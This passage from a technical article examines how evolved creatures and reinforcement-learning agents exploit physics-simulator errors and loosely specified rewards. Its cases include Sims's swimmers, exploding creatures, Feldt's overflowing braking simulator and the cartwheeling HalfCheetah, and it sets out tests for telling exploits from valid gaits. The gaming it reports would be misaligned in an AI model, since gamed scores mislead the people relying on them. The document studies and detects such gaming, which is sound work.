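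| 20 | 3.2 | 1.04 | 50 |
| 40 | 6.4 | 1.16 | 2.8 million |

Joint friction or water drag would hide a gain of 4% per second, so a programmer who tests the engine on slow movements would not notice it. Halving the time step cuts the fifty-fold gain to about seven-fold, but twitching 1.4 times as fast brings it back to about fifty-fold.

A small change to the method helps far more. The semi-implicit Euler method updates the velocity first and uses the new velocity to update the position:

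$$v' = v - h\,\omega^2 x, \qquad x' = x + h\,v' .$$

This doesn't conserve the true energy, but it exactly conserves a similar quantity, $v^2 + \omega^2 x^2 - h\omega^2 x v$. As long as $\omega h$ is below 2, the states with a given value of this quantity lie on an ellipse, so the position and speed stay bounded. In the example, where $\omega h$ is 0.2, the energy rises and falls by up to 22% but doesn't grow over time.

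When $\omega h$ exceeds 2, the ellipse becomes a hyperbola, which extends to infinity. At $\omega h = 2.5$, each step soon multiplies the swing's size by 4 and its energy by 16. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, the limit is 200 radians per second, or about 32 cycles per second. The semi-implicit method therefore remains stable for much faster twitching, but only up to this limit.

### Sims's twitching swimmers

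Sims's simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. Lehman and colleagues report that when he evolved creatures to swim, some twitched small body parts so quickly that integration errors accumulated. The errors supplied "free energy" that drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds.

Drag may explain why the parts were small. In Sims's simulated water, a moving surface met a resisting force proportional to its area and speed. If $c$ is the strength of the drag on a part and $m$ its mass, one explicit step changes its velocity to

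$$v' = \left(1 - \frac{hc}{m}\right) v .$$

Real drag can only slow the part down. In the simulation, the part reverses direction if $hc/m$ exceeds 1, and if the ratio exceeds 2, it moves backward faster than it was moving forward. At 2.5, a single step multiplies its kinetic energy by 2.25. Halving every dimension divides a part's area by four but its mass by eight, which doubles the ratio, so smaller parts reach these thresholds first. The semi-implicit method wouldn't fix this, because the drag would still depend on the old velocity. Lehman and colleagues don't trace the forces, so drag is only a plausible contributor.

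The system Sims published in 1994 used a more careful method, Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg, which evaluates the acceleration at several points within each step, estimates the error and adjusts the step length. A creature that twitches faster is therefore simulated in shorter steps. The simulator for the soft robots that shed their cells instead set the time step from the number of cells. Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any remaining energy leak, even one caused by rounding.

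#### Creatures that exploded

Using a ready-made physics engine didn't remove the problem. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 with a commercial engine, MathEngine. They generally used a time step of 0.05 seconds, at which even the semi-implicit method fails for anything that oscillates faster than 40 radians per second (6.4 cycles per second). Their creatures moved their joints with PD controllers, which act like springs, and a stiff spring on a light limb can easily oscillate faster than that.

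Taylor and Massey tried to limit the forces at the joints, but some creatures still evolved to move too violently for the simulation's time step. Numerical errors then built up until the creature "exploded" and its parts flew off in random directions. A shorter step would have slowed a search that already took four to eight hours per run on a PC.

Instead, they counted the engine's warnings for each creature and stopped the simulation when the count passed a threshold or when they detected an explosion, for example from very high speeds. These checks catch a creature that breaks the engine outright, but a swimmer that gains a little energy from each stroke could stay below the threshold and keep its advantage.

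### Feldt's aircraft brakes

A simulation can also fail when a number becomes too large for the computer to store. A whole number that exceeds its limit typically wraps around, like a car's odometer returning to zero. A floating-point number, the usual format for physical quantities, normally becomes "infinity", and further calculations can turn that into "not a number".

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software researcher at Chalmers University of Technology, used evolutionary search to write programs that brake landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the program controls the pressure on the drums. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999), the program sets the pressure every 10 metres and must stop aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes, arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, within 335 metres. It must also keep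 the forces on the cable, the hook and the pilot below set limits. Each failure adds a penalty, so a perfect program scores zero.

Feldt expected the search to take many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, whose collection includes his account, it produced nearly perfect programs almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The programs were creating such an enormous force as the hook caught the cable that the value overflowed and sometimes came out as zero, which the scoring treated as no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. A force of zero satisfied three of the four requirements, which were upper limits on force.

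The true force can't have been zero if the aircraft stopped. At the highest energy in the requirements, 88.1 million joules, stopping within 335 metres takes an average force of at least 263,000 newtons. The simulator must therefore have slowed the aircraft using a calculation that the overflow didn't always affect. The zero is also odd because an ordinary floating-point overflow would have given infinity and failed every limit. An integer somewhere in the calculation would explain the wrap-around, but Lehman and colleagues don't identify one.

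The task was much harder without this loophole. Feldt's 1999 paper tested 400 evolved programs on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. Many programs braked light, fast aircraft too sharply for the pilot, and many couldn't stop the heaviest, fastest ones in time. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, calls the evaluation environment a single point of failure, because one environment scores every program. The same is true of a simulated walking task. If the reward subtracts a penalty for hard contacts and the contact force overflows to zero, the most violent landing gets no penalty.

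### The cartwheeling HalfCheetah

HalfCheetah's reward has no contact penalty to corrupt, but it also sets no upper limit on speed. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) made the simulated body run fast enough to crash MuJoCo. They were testing whether software could choose a learning algorithm's settings better than human experts, not looking for exploits.

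Their algorithm, PETS, is model-based, meaning it learns to predict how the body will move and uses the predictions to plan. It trains several neural networks on recorded motion. Before each command, it uses the cross-entropy method to search for a sequence of future commands with a high predicted return, then carries out only the start of that sequence. Its settings include how fast the networks learn and how many steps ahead it plans.

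Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing these settings with one another and with settings that experts had tuned by hand. Random search tried 40 fixed combinations. Hyperband gave many combinations a short trial and continued with the best. Population-based training ran many agents side by side and, every five episodes, replaced the worst fifth with altered copies of the best fifth. The fourth method, population-based training with backtracking, could also bring back successful agents from earlier in training. Each full HalfCheetah run lasted 300 episodes of 1,000 steps.

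The automatically tuned agents had 1.5 to 2 times the final return of the hand-tuned ones on Hopper, and about ten times on HalfCheetah. The five best HalfCheetah agents from population-based training reached an average return of around 50,000, which under the standard reward is a mean speed of just over 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres per hour. Instead of running, some agents had found a rolling gait in which the cheetah cartwheels continuously, and some of these cartwheels became so fast that the simulation stopped with an overflow error.

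Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give an example of the resulting warning in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, a blog post about the study. MuJoCo reports an infinite, undefined or huge acceleration 40.42 seconds into the simulation, about four fifths of the way through an episode. Unlike Hopper, HalfCheetah has no rule that ends an episode when this happens.

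#### Whether the speed came from an error

The engine's integration error is probably large at 50 metres per second. In a rough calculation that treats the cheetah as a rolling wheel with a radius of half a metre, it turns at 100 radians per second, or 57° in each 0.01-second engine step, compared with about 6° at 5 metres per second. Its outer parts also need an acceleration of 5,000 metres per second squared, over 500 times gravity, to stay on their circular path.

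However, this doesn't establish that the error produced the speed. The cheetah may have reached it using its idealized motors, and the physics engine may have failed only at the end. The overflow itself added no reward because it stopped the run. Zhang and colleagues blame a bug in MuJoCo in one place and a bug in the HalfCheetah environment in another, and say the second lets the forward speed rise to infinity. They don't report repeating the cartwheel with a shorter time step. A slow cartwheel is physically possible, so the motion could start as an unnatural gait and become a simulator exploit only as it speeds up.

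The task was misspecified either way, because the cartwheel scored far more than a run. *Specification Gaming Examples* therefore lists the behavior as an exploit of the forward-velocity reward and the overflow as the result.

Lambert and colleagues call the cartwheel exploitative but also count it as evidence that existing algorithms have untapped potential. They conclude that the field needs new simulators and tasks, since a benchmark score is only a stand-in for real-world performance. The result supports the call for new tasks more clearly than it supports the claim about potential. A ten-fold return from cartwheeling isn't evidence of better running, and the smaller gain on Hopper, where the study reports no such trick, is a fairer measure of what tuning achieved.

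### Whether stronger search finds more errors

The hand-tuned version of PETS never came near the cartwheel's returns, so the problem appeared only with better optimisation. Krakovna and colleagues describe this pattern. Another comparison in the study supports the same conclusion. When population-based training copied an agent without its recorded experience, the top agents' return fell by 75% in the experiment that tuned the networks' training. That would put them near 12,500, closer to a fast run than to the cartwheel.

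But a search that is better at protecting good behaviour can miss the exploit. With backtracking, population-based training replaced agents that stumbled or fell with earlier ones that ran well. The whole population reliably learned a fast run, and when the researchers tuned the planning settings, most of these agents finished near 10,000. An agent had to fall before it could learn to roll, so running was a local optimum here. (Irpan's cheetah had the opposite problem, since falling over kept it from learning to run.)

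Later tuning efforts don't show steady progress towards the cartwheel either. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) reports that an automated search raised HalfCheetah's return from 3,512 to 7,622, with about 69 failed experiments. *ALMAB-DC* (2026) compares six ways of choosing settings, and the best reached 9,602. Under the standard reward, the two highest returns correspond to speeds between 7.6 and 10.2 metres per second, about the speed of Zhang and colleagues' runners. Neither result includes a description of the gait, and *ALMAB-DC* reports that a search with a budget of 50 trials took only 560 seconds, which is very short for full training runs. Still, extensive tuning evidently doesn't lead every learner to the same error.

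Finding an error does not always take a powerful search. Feldt's programs overflowed the force calculation long before the search could have solved the braking problem, and Sims's swimmers came from a simple evolutionary algorithm in the early 1990s. Whether a search finds an error depends on how easily it can reach the error from its starting behaviour. A single huge force or a quick twitch is easy to find by chance, but a continuous cartwheel is harder because the body must fall, keep its momentum and land in a position from which it can roll again.

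Planning ahead may make that sequence easier to find. By default, PETS plans 30 commands (1.5 seconds) ahead for HalfCheetah, which is long enough to include a fall and the push that follows it. *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020) had already reported that, with a different planning method, the cheetah tended to flip upside down as its speed increased. The researchers gave the body's tilt more weight in the reward and ended the episode when it tilted more than 90° either way, which would stop a cartwheel a quarter of the way through its first turn.

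## Tests that separate a simulator error from an odd but physically valid gait

Zhang and colleagues could have checked their cartwheeling cheetah for simulator error by running it again with a shorter time step. The cheetah should have slowed down if its speed came from integration errors, and kept most of its speed if the motors produced it. This is the easiest of five tests for a suspicious gait. The others, roughly from easiest to hardest, are an energy audit, a move to another physics engine, added noise and a trial on a real robot.

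No single test is conclusive. A simulator exploit is a motion that would fail under correct physics, and no engine available for testing it has entirely correct physics. Testing on a real robot avoids this problem, but the robot's weight, motors and sensors never quite match those of the simulated body.

### A finer time step

Integration errors shrink with the time step, so a gait that depends on them should lose reward when the engine takes smaller steps. If a tester cuts HalfCheetah's time step from 0.01 to 0.001 seconds, the engine has to take 50 steps per command instead of five to keep the policy at 20 commands a second. If the number stays at five, the policy issues 200 commands a second, and a drop in reward is not evidence that the gait depended on integration errors. Version 5 of the task made the number of engine steps per command a setting and again lets users load their own model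 of the body, according to the Farama Foundation's version history.

The tester should rerun the policy itself, not a recording of its commands, because a recording can't correct the body's balance. Even then, the two runs will soon differ in detail. If a small difference between them doubles every fifth of a second, a gap of one micrometre grows to 3.3 cm in three seconds, although neither run contains a serious error. The tester therefore has to compare average speed over many episodes, not the body's path.

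Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2015), in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, measured this divergence over short intervals, before it could grow. They simulated each system with a step of 1/64 of a millisecond to get a reference motion. Then they restarted the engine from points along that motion, using longer steps of up to 32 milliseconds, and measured how far the bodies drifted from the reference. They compared MuJoCo, which they developed, with Bullet, ODE and two engines designed for games, PhysX and Havok. MuJoCo drifted least by orders of magnitude, even in a test with 27 falling capsules, where it was the slowest engine. PhysX and Havok drifted most.

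Each engine's reference came from the engine itself, so the comparison measures integration error but not errors in the physical model. Testing a gait at a finer time step has the same limit. If the engine's friction law gives extra grip along the diagonal, a gait can exploit that grip at any time step. A large loss of speed at the finer step is a reason to suspect an exploit, but a gait that keeps its speed may still depend on a faulty contact model.

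### An energy audit

An energy audit leaves the physics as it is and compares the energy that the body gains with the work that its motors do. While a torque $\tau_i$ stays constant, its work is the torque times the change in the joint's angle, $\Delta q_i$. Adding this up over all joints and engine steps gives the motors' total work:

$$W = \sum_{\text{steps}} \sum_i \tau_i\, \Delta q_i .$$

A floor that doesn't move can't supply energy, and friction only removes it. If $\Delta E$ is the change in the body's energy, including its height and any springs in its joints, correct physics therefore requires

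$$\Delta E \le W .$$

A 10 kg body that accelerates from rest to 10 metres per second on level ground gains 500 joules of kinetic energy. If its motors did 420 joules of work, at least 80 joules came from a simulator error.

The audit can miss an exploit, because friction may remove the false energy as fast as the engine adds it. For example, if a 10 kg body slides on its back at a steady 2 metres per second with a friction coefficient of 0.4, friction should remove about 78 joules per second, assuming the back carries the body's whole weight. If the motors supply only 50 joules per second, the other 28 must come from another source, but the body's total energy doesn't rise, so the inequality still holds. The tester has to calculate the expected friction loss separately to find the gap.

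Another test is whether the simulator conserves momentum. Erez and colleagues turned their humanoid into an "astronaut" by removing the ground and gravity. No external force acts on such a body, so its total momentum must stay constant however its joints move. A similar test might explain why the robot with hooked legs slides in Code Bullet's video. If its centre of mass started to move while it floated, the forces between its legs would not be cancelling, but if the centre stayed still, the slide would depend on contact with the floor.

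Physics engines violate conservation laws slightly even during ordinary motion, so the tester needs a baseline. A simulated astronaut floating with joint limits, contacts and motors switched off should keep its energy, and Erez and colleagues found that MuJoCo's Runge-Kutta integrator conserved it orders of magnitude better than the other methods. But engines that track each body part separately conserved linear momentum better than MuJoCo, which calculates in joint angles. A small violation of a conservation law in MuJoCo may therefore have nothing to do with the gait.

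### Another physics engine

Testing the gait in another engine can catch errors that a finer time step leaves in place, because the other engine usually has a different contact model. *Bridging the Reality Gap* (Eaton, 2016) used two simulators to evolve whole-body motion for the Nao, a small humanoid robot. Frameworks such as Isaac Lab have since made this test easier by letting a tester switch solvers without rebuilding the whole task.

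The second engine may be the less accurate one. Erez and colleagues found these limits in their test of a simulated hand gripping a capsule:

| Engine | Longest time step that held the capsule (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Bullet | 1/32 |
| ODE | 1/4 |
| PhysX | 2 |
| MuJoCo | 16 |

Each trial used double the time step of the one before, so each limit is accurate only to within a factor of two. All four engines held the capsule at small enough steps, so the grip was valid under all four physical models. At HalfCheetah's step of 10 milliseconds, however, only MuJoCo would have held it. A tester who moved this grip from MuJoCo to PhysX at 10 milliseconds might conclude that it exploited an error in MuJoCo, when the error was in PhysX. Before comparing two engines, the tester should shorten the time step in each until the results stop changing.

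Success in a second engine can also mislead, because the two engines may share an error. Erez and colleagues trace the methods, if not the code, of many current engines to MathEngine, the engine in which Taylor and Massey's creatures exploded. All five engines they compare also use Euler integration to step through contacts, although MuJoCo offers an alternative.

The controller also affects the result. Erez and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of four engines that used SIMBICON, a walking controller so robust that the choice of engine made little difference. By contrast, some contacts are so sensitive that hardly any controller could handle them. *Predictable behavior during contact simulation* compares Bullet, DART, MuJoCo and ODE on whether small changes in the starting conditions lead to predictable changes in the outcome. A valid gait can look fragile in an engine where the changes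 in outcome are unpredictable.

### Noise in the physics and sensors

A tester can add random errors to the sensor readings, motor forces or friction and check whether the gait still works. This can expose a motion that depends on exact timing or perfect repetition, but some exploits don't need exact timing. In the earlier example, the body that bounced off a stiff simulated spring gained energy on average over all landing times, so random timing would make each bounce less predictable but wouldn't remove the false energy.

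Designers can also add noise during training, so that the search never settles on a motion that needs perfect conditions. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested how much noise works best. They measured the noise in the sensors and motors of a Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, then evolved controllers for it in simulation with no noise, the measured amount and twice that amount. The robot had to either avoid obstacles or find a lamp. They did five runs for each task and noise level, transferred all 30 controllers to the real robot, and scored out of 10 how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

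| Noise in the simulation | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when finding the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| as measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The measured amount of noise gave the best match in both tasks. The evidence is limited, since the researchers judged the match by eye and scores for individual controllers overlapped between noise levels. The tasks also used a small wheeled robot with very accurate motors, which is much easier to simulate than a walking robot.

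The individual failures are more informative than the averages. One controller evolved without noise circled the room by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off this route and hit objects, because the controller was blind on one side. Another controller, evolved with double noise, depended on the extra noise. When it faced the lamp directly, both of its light sensors were just below the level that would drive it forward, and the noise regularly pushed them over. On the real robot, with its quieter sensors, the controller jittered from side to side and hardly approached the lamp. (Few engineers would think of ordering a worse sensor.)

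A search can also exploit noise added to the simulator. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) points out that it is hard to choose what to make noisy, and how, for walking robots. Jakobi, who later evolved a controller for an eight-legged robot with added noise, gave no general method for making that choice, according to the paper.

### A trial on the real robot

Mouret and colleagues found a large gap between simulation and reality even for a simple walking robot. The robot had four legs and eight motors, each motor followed a sine wave, and only two numbers determined the whole gait. They evolved these numbers in Bullet to maximize the distance covered in 10 seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits averaged 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm on the robot. The standard deviation on the robot was 425 mm, larger than the average, so some gaits presumably transferred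 well and others hardly at all.

With only two numbers to vary, the researchers could map nearly every possible gait. They ran 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the real robot, which walked for more than 15 hours in total. The simulated map had four main peaks where the robot went far, while the real map seemed to have one. The high areas of the two maps overlapped in a small zone around a single peak. There, many gaits covered over 900 mm in both simulation and reality, about as far as gaits that engineers had tuned by hand.

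#### Choosing gaits by predicted transfer

Running thousands of real trials for every robot is impractical, so Mouret and colleagues developed a way to predict which gaits will transfer from simulation using about ten real trials. They describe each simulated gait by the distance it covers, the robot's average height and its final heading. Every 20 generations, the algorithm picks the gait that differs most from the rest of the population. The researchers run that gait on the robot and measure how far its real path departs from the simulated one. The algorithm predicts this error for an untested gait from the measured errors of tested gaits, giving more weight to similar ones. It then selects for gaits that go far in simulation and have a small predicted error.

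The prediction can sometimes rely on a crude sign instead of a better simulator. Mouret and colleagues note that simulated robots often bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a limit on height would flag these gaits. On the real robot, the gaits chosen by this method went further than those from every other approach tested, including evolution directly on the robot with 20 trials. Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues applied the same idea to DARwIn-OP, a humanoid robot, in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*.

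The method sacrifices some speed. The best possible gait in simulation and the best possible gait in reality each covered about 1,500 mm, and the method found neither. The simulator may predict the fastest real gaits badly, in which case the method rejects them even though they are physically valid.

### Brittle gaits that look like exploits

Mouret and colleagues give two reasons why gaits failed on the robot. Bullet's contact model was too crude to simulate slipping accurately, so a gait could gain distance from grip or slip that the real floor didn't provide. Fast, unstable gaits were also sensitive to small inaccuracies. Any small change would upset such a gait, including one that makes the physics more accurate, so it could fail on the robot even if it gained nothing from a simulator error.

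Policies are often brittle, so a physically valid gait can fail any of the tests except the energy audit. The walkers that Reda and colleagues trained from a narrow range of starting poses did badly from other poses, although the physics hadn't changed. In the arm experiment by Ahn and colleagues, a smoother policy from the same simulator transferred far better than the ordinary one, so an unphysical task can't explain the difference.

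To check whether an odd gait depends on a simulator error, a tester can compare the effect of a finer time step with the effect of disturbances, such as pushes or noisy commands, in the original simulator, where the suspected error remains. The tester can set the size of the disturbances using an ordinary gait trained on the same body with the same algorithm. If the finer time step lowers the ordinary gait's return by 5%, the disturbances should also lower it by 5%. An odd gait that withstands these disturbances but fails at the finer time step probably depended on the error.

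A gait that fails both tests is brittle, but it may also be an exploit. To find out, the tester can continue training the policy with the finer time step. If the policy soon regains its speed with the same motion, the motion was physically valid and the original commands were just too sensitive to small changes.

| Type of gait | Matched push in the original simulator | Finer time step | After more training at the finer step |
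|---|---|---|---|
| valid and robust | survives | survives | no retraining needed |
| valid but brittle | fails | fails | same motion recovers |
| robust exploit | survives | fails | same motion doesn't recover |
| brittle exploit | fails | fails | same motion doesn't recover |

The table is for a suspected exploit of integration error. For a suspected contact error, the last two columns would use an engine with a better contact model. Failure to recover is weaker evidence than recovery because the search may have got stuck, so the tester should also retrain the ordinary gait in the same way to check that the training method can adapt at all.

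Testing at a coarser time step can also help distinguish the two. A valid but brittle gait should get worse whether the time step is made finer or coarser, but the false energy from a stiff floor grows with the square of the time step, so an exploit may move faster at 0.02 seconds than at 0.01. This test doesn't always work, since an exploit can also depend on one exact time step.

A brittle behaviour and an exploit can be the same thing when the simulator's fault is too little noise. Jakobi and colleagues' room-circling controller is an example. Small errors in its turns ruined the route, and it benefited from a simulator that left those errors out.

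### When the benchmark itself changes

Software updates also change a simulated task, so a score or an odd gait from an old paper may not reappear in the current version. Kuznetsov, Grishin and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the contact forces in the observations were zero when they used MuJoCo 2.0 with Gym versions up to at least 0.15.4. A policy that had learned to react to contact forces at its feet would lose that input, even though the floor and the body hadn't changed. The researchers considered results from this setup incomparable with earlier work and ran their MuJoCo experiments on version 1.5 instead. They don't report how much the zeros changed the scores or the gaits.

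Version 5 of the Gymnasium tasks corrects the survival bonus in Walker2D, which lowers a Walker2D score by at most 1 point because, with the default settings, the episode ends on the step where the walker falls. It also fixes Humanoid's contact penalty, so the same hard landing scores lower than it did in version 4.

Correcting the friction of Walker2D's right foot changes the motion itself. A gait that relied on the slippery foot may stumble in version 5. It still wouldn't be a simulator exploit, because a real foot could be that slippery, even though the old value was a poor choice for the task.

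The Farama Foundation's version history for HalfCheetah lists no correction to the physics or the reward in version 5. But successive versions of the task have required newer releases of MuJoCo, so anyone reproducing an old exploit needs to know the MuJoCo release as well as the task name.

An engine update may have caused a simulated cheetah to move backward. *Unexpected policy behavior in halfcheetah ARS example* (hdelecki, 2023), a bug report on Dojo, another physics engine, describes a run of its half-cheetah example in which the average reward was about −23 and the body tended to move backward, quite unlike what the documentation had led the user to expect. A commenter replied that many changes to the simulation and its contacts could have broken the example, because training was sensitive to these settings and to the reward, but didn't identify a cause. The example trained a new policy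 from scratch, so the failure didn't come from using an old gait with new physics.

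## How many motions satisfy one task, and what narrows them

A gait that passes every test for simulator error is a valid way to achieve its return, however odd it looks. Other gaits may achieve about the same return, in which case the reward does not favor the one the designer had in mind. Researchers who searched for such alternatives found many. Designers rule most of them out by adding reward terms, recorded examples and restrictions, all of which have drawbacks.

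### A definition from supervised learning

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied the same problem in models that learn from labelled examples, such as medical images paired with diagnoses. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do about equally well on fresh examples of the same kind as the training data. These models can behave very differently in real use, but neither training nor ordinary testing distinguishes them, so arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one training produces. D'Amour and colleagues expose the differences with stress tests, which evaluate behaviour that the usual score doesn't measure.

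The definition carries over to gaits if the return takes the place of the test score. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy, $J^*$ the best return possible and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance. The policies that do about equally well are

$$\Pi_\varepsilon = \{\pi : J(\pi) \ge J^* - \varepsilon\}.$$

In an under-specified task, the motions that come close to the best possible return, $J^*$, include unintended ones as well as the intended one. New terrain, a broken leg or a real robot can serve as the stress test. A HalfCheetah episode contains 6,000 joint commands but produces a single return, so it would be surprising if only one motion came close to $J^*$. Nobody knows $J^*$ for a walking body, so researchers use the best return found so far or a conventional pass mark, and which motions qualify can depend on that choice.

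D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the best-scoring model necessarily has the fault. In one of their examples, a model that diagnosed skin lesions relied on the ink marks doctors drew around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information about the doctors' judgment, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. In control, the counterpart of structural failure is a misspecified task.

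When researchers repeat the training, a structural fault should appear in every model, while an under-specified procedure produces models with different faults. By this standard, the prosthetics task at one fixed speed was under-specified, since team Firework's skeletons learned several different odd gaits that earned almost the same reward. In reinforcement learning, runs also differ when some get stuck at a low return, so different gaits are evidence of under-specification only if their returns are close.

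### A hundred humanoids

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained MuJoCo's Humanoid from 100 random seeds and found many gaits. They could repeat the training this often because their method took little computation. Each joint command was a weighted sum of the observations, with no neural network. The search changed all the weights slightly at random, tried both the change and its opposite, and moved the weights towards whichever scored better.

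The search found many distinct gaits, including hopping on one leg, walking backwards and moving in a swirling motion. In a blog post about the experiments, Recht (2018) shows four gaits that reach a return of 6,000, the passing threshold from an earlier paper, and says none looks particularly realistic.

The Humanoid can reach a return of 6,000 by walking slowly or hopping on one leg. The survival bonus supplies 5,000 points even if it stands still, which is twice the threshold of 2,500 that Mania and colleagues note one earlier paper had used. The remaining 1,000 points have to come from moving. Humanoid earns 1.25 points per step for each metre per second of forward speed, so it needs to average about 0.8 metres per second, plus a little more to cover the penalties.

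The odd gaits are equally good solutions if the standard is reaching the pass mark of 6,000, but not necessarily if it is total reward. The best policy earned 11,600, which takes an average speed of at least 5.3 metres per second, so a gait that only just reaches 6,000 is far from the best. Mania and colleagues found the odd gaits on seeds where training was slow, and they discuss them as examples of local optima. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that the pass mark leaves the gait under-specified, but weaker evidence that the reward does.

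A higher return didn't produce the intended motion either. Recht says even the top performer has a "very goofy gait" that might not work in reality. He also points out that MuJoCo smooths the contacts with the ground, which makes walking easier, so some of these gaits may get part of their return from the simulator.

### A robot with 13,000 gaits

The humanoids' variety came from the random seed, whereas Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) searched for variety on purpose in *Robots that can adapt like animals*. Their six-legged robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers determined its gait. They sorted simulated gaits by the share of time that each foot spent on the ground, using five levels from 0% to 100%. Five levels for six feet give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, and they searched for the fastest gait in each one.

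It filled about 13,000 of them, or 83%, which shows that a robot can walk with almost any pattern of foot contact. The gaits differed in speed, so 13,000 isn't the number of solutions to "walk as fast as possible".

One of the combinations required every foot to be on the ground 0% of the time. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team assumed this was impossible until the search returned a solution. The video showed a robot that had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The measure counted only contact by the feet, and the researchers had assumed that a robot could not walk on anything else. The motion doesn't depend on an error in the simulated physics, since an elbow can push against the floor as a foot can.

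The variety of gaits helped the robot recover from damage. The researchers shortened, disconnected or removed legs on the real machine, which cut the speed of a standard hand-designed gait from 0.24 metres per second to about 0.04. The robot then tried gaits from its collection, starting with the most promising, and used each result to update its predictions for similar gaits. It found a gait that worked after about eight trials, which took roughly a minute. With one leg missing, the median speed was 0.21 metres per second.

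A gait that barely uses the middle left leg would look like a pointless limp on an intact robot, but it is one of the few good gaits left if the robot loses that leg. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, damage is a stress test, and speed on an intact robot doesn't predict which gaits will still work after it.

### Gaits that tie on flat ground

Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, apply the idea of under-specification to a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. They point out that walking on flat ground at a requested speed fixes the body's velocity but not how the legs move or how high the torso is. An ordinary policy settles on one solution, while theirs takes eight extra inputs that select the solution. These include foot timing, stepping frequency, stance width and body height, which ranged from 10 to 45 cm in training.

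The policy was trained only on flat ground, then tested in simulation among randomly placed platforms up to 16 cm high. Diagonal pairs of legs move together in a trot, and legs on the same side do so in a pace. In a bound the front and hind pairs alternate, and in a pronk all four legs push off at once. The last row shows a policy trained without any prescribed gait. All figures are fractions of the maximum, averaged over three training runs.

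| Gait | Speed tracking on flat ground | Speed tracking on platforms | Time before falling on platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Pronk | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Pace | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Bound | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| None prescribed | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

On flat ground, every gait lasted the full ten seconds, and the trot and the pronk were almost equal at following the requested speed. The bound followed it less closely. On the platforms, the pronk followed the speed better, but the trot stayed up longer, for 8.8 seconds against 8.2. A designer couldn't have chosen between the trot and the pronk from their flat-ground scores, and the right choice depends on whether following the speed or staying upright matters more.

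These differences are modest. The demonstrations on the real robot are more striking, though each is a single case in which a human operator picked the settings. The robot could sprint on slippery ground with quick steps but not with slow ones. On stairs, it needed slow steps and a high foot swing. It also crawled under a bar 22 cm above the ground by lowering its body, which the policy without a prescribed gait couldn't do because it had learned only one body height.

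Energy use differed much more than speed tracking did. At 1 metre per second, the trot used 24 joules of mechanical energy per second and the policy without a prescribed gait used 35, 46% more for almost the same score on flat ground. The reward penalized torque and joint speed separately but not their product, so it didn't measure this energy. At 3 metres per second the figures were 98 and 102, a difference well within the variation in the measurements.

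The order in which gaits appear during training depends on how easy each is to learn. Margolis and Agrawal found that trotting and pronking dominated early in training, while pacing and bounding took longer to discover. A search that stops at the first adequate gait will tend to find the easiest one to learn, even if several gaits would satisfy the task equally well.

### HalfCheetah on a timer

A policy can also satisfy a task while ignoring most of what it could observe. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) tests controllers that generate joint movements without using the robot's state. It suggests that earlier researchers didn't try this on the standard benchmarks because they believed stable walking needs feedback. A short program by the GitHub user araffin, *Minimal implementation to solve the HalfCheetah env using open-loop oscillators*, controls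 HalfCheetah this way.

Each of the six joints has an oscillator that sets its target angle:

$$\bar q_i = a_i \sin\theta_i + b_i .$$

The phase $\theta_i$ advances at 3.865 cycles per second while the sine is positive and at 4.622 while it is negative. The six joints share these two rates, and each has its own amplitude $a_i$, offset $b_i$ and starting phase. Twenty numbers therefore define the whole gait. One cycle takes 0.24 seconds, during which HalfCheetah receives only four or five commands. The target for the front foot joint swings by only about 5° in each direction, while the target for the back shin swings by 109°.

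The controller gets some feedback, because the PD formula uses the joints' angles and speeds to compute the torques. But nothing in the program reads the torso's height, tilt or speed, so if the cheetah landed upside down, its legs would keep moving in the same rhythm.

A high HalfCheetah return isn't evidence that a policy has learned to balance or correct its stride. A policy that reacts to the tilt of its torso might earn the same return as one that moves its joints using only timers, and the benchmark wouldn't distinguish them unless it included something like a push or a slope.

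### Energy and symmetry

The first additions that designers tend to reach for are principles from biology. Animals usually avoid wasted effort, and healthy animals walk about the same way on both sides. Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, wanted natural gaits without using recordings of real movement or knowledge of a particular body. Their reward for one step is, in slightly simplified form,

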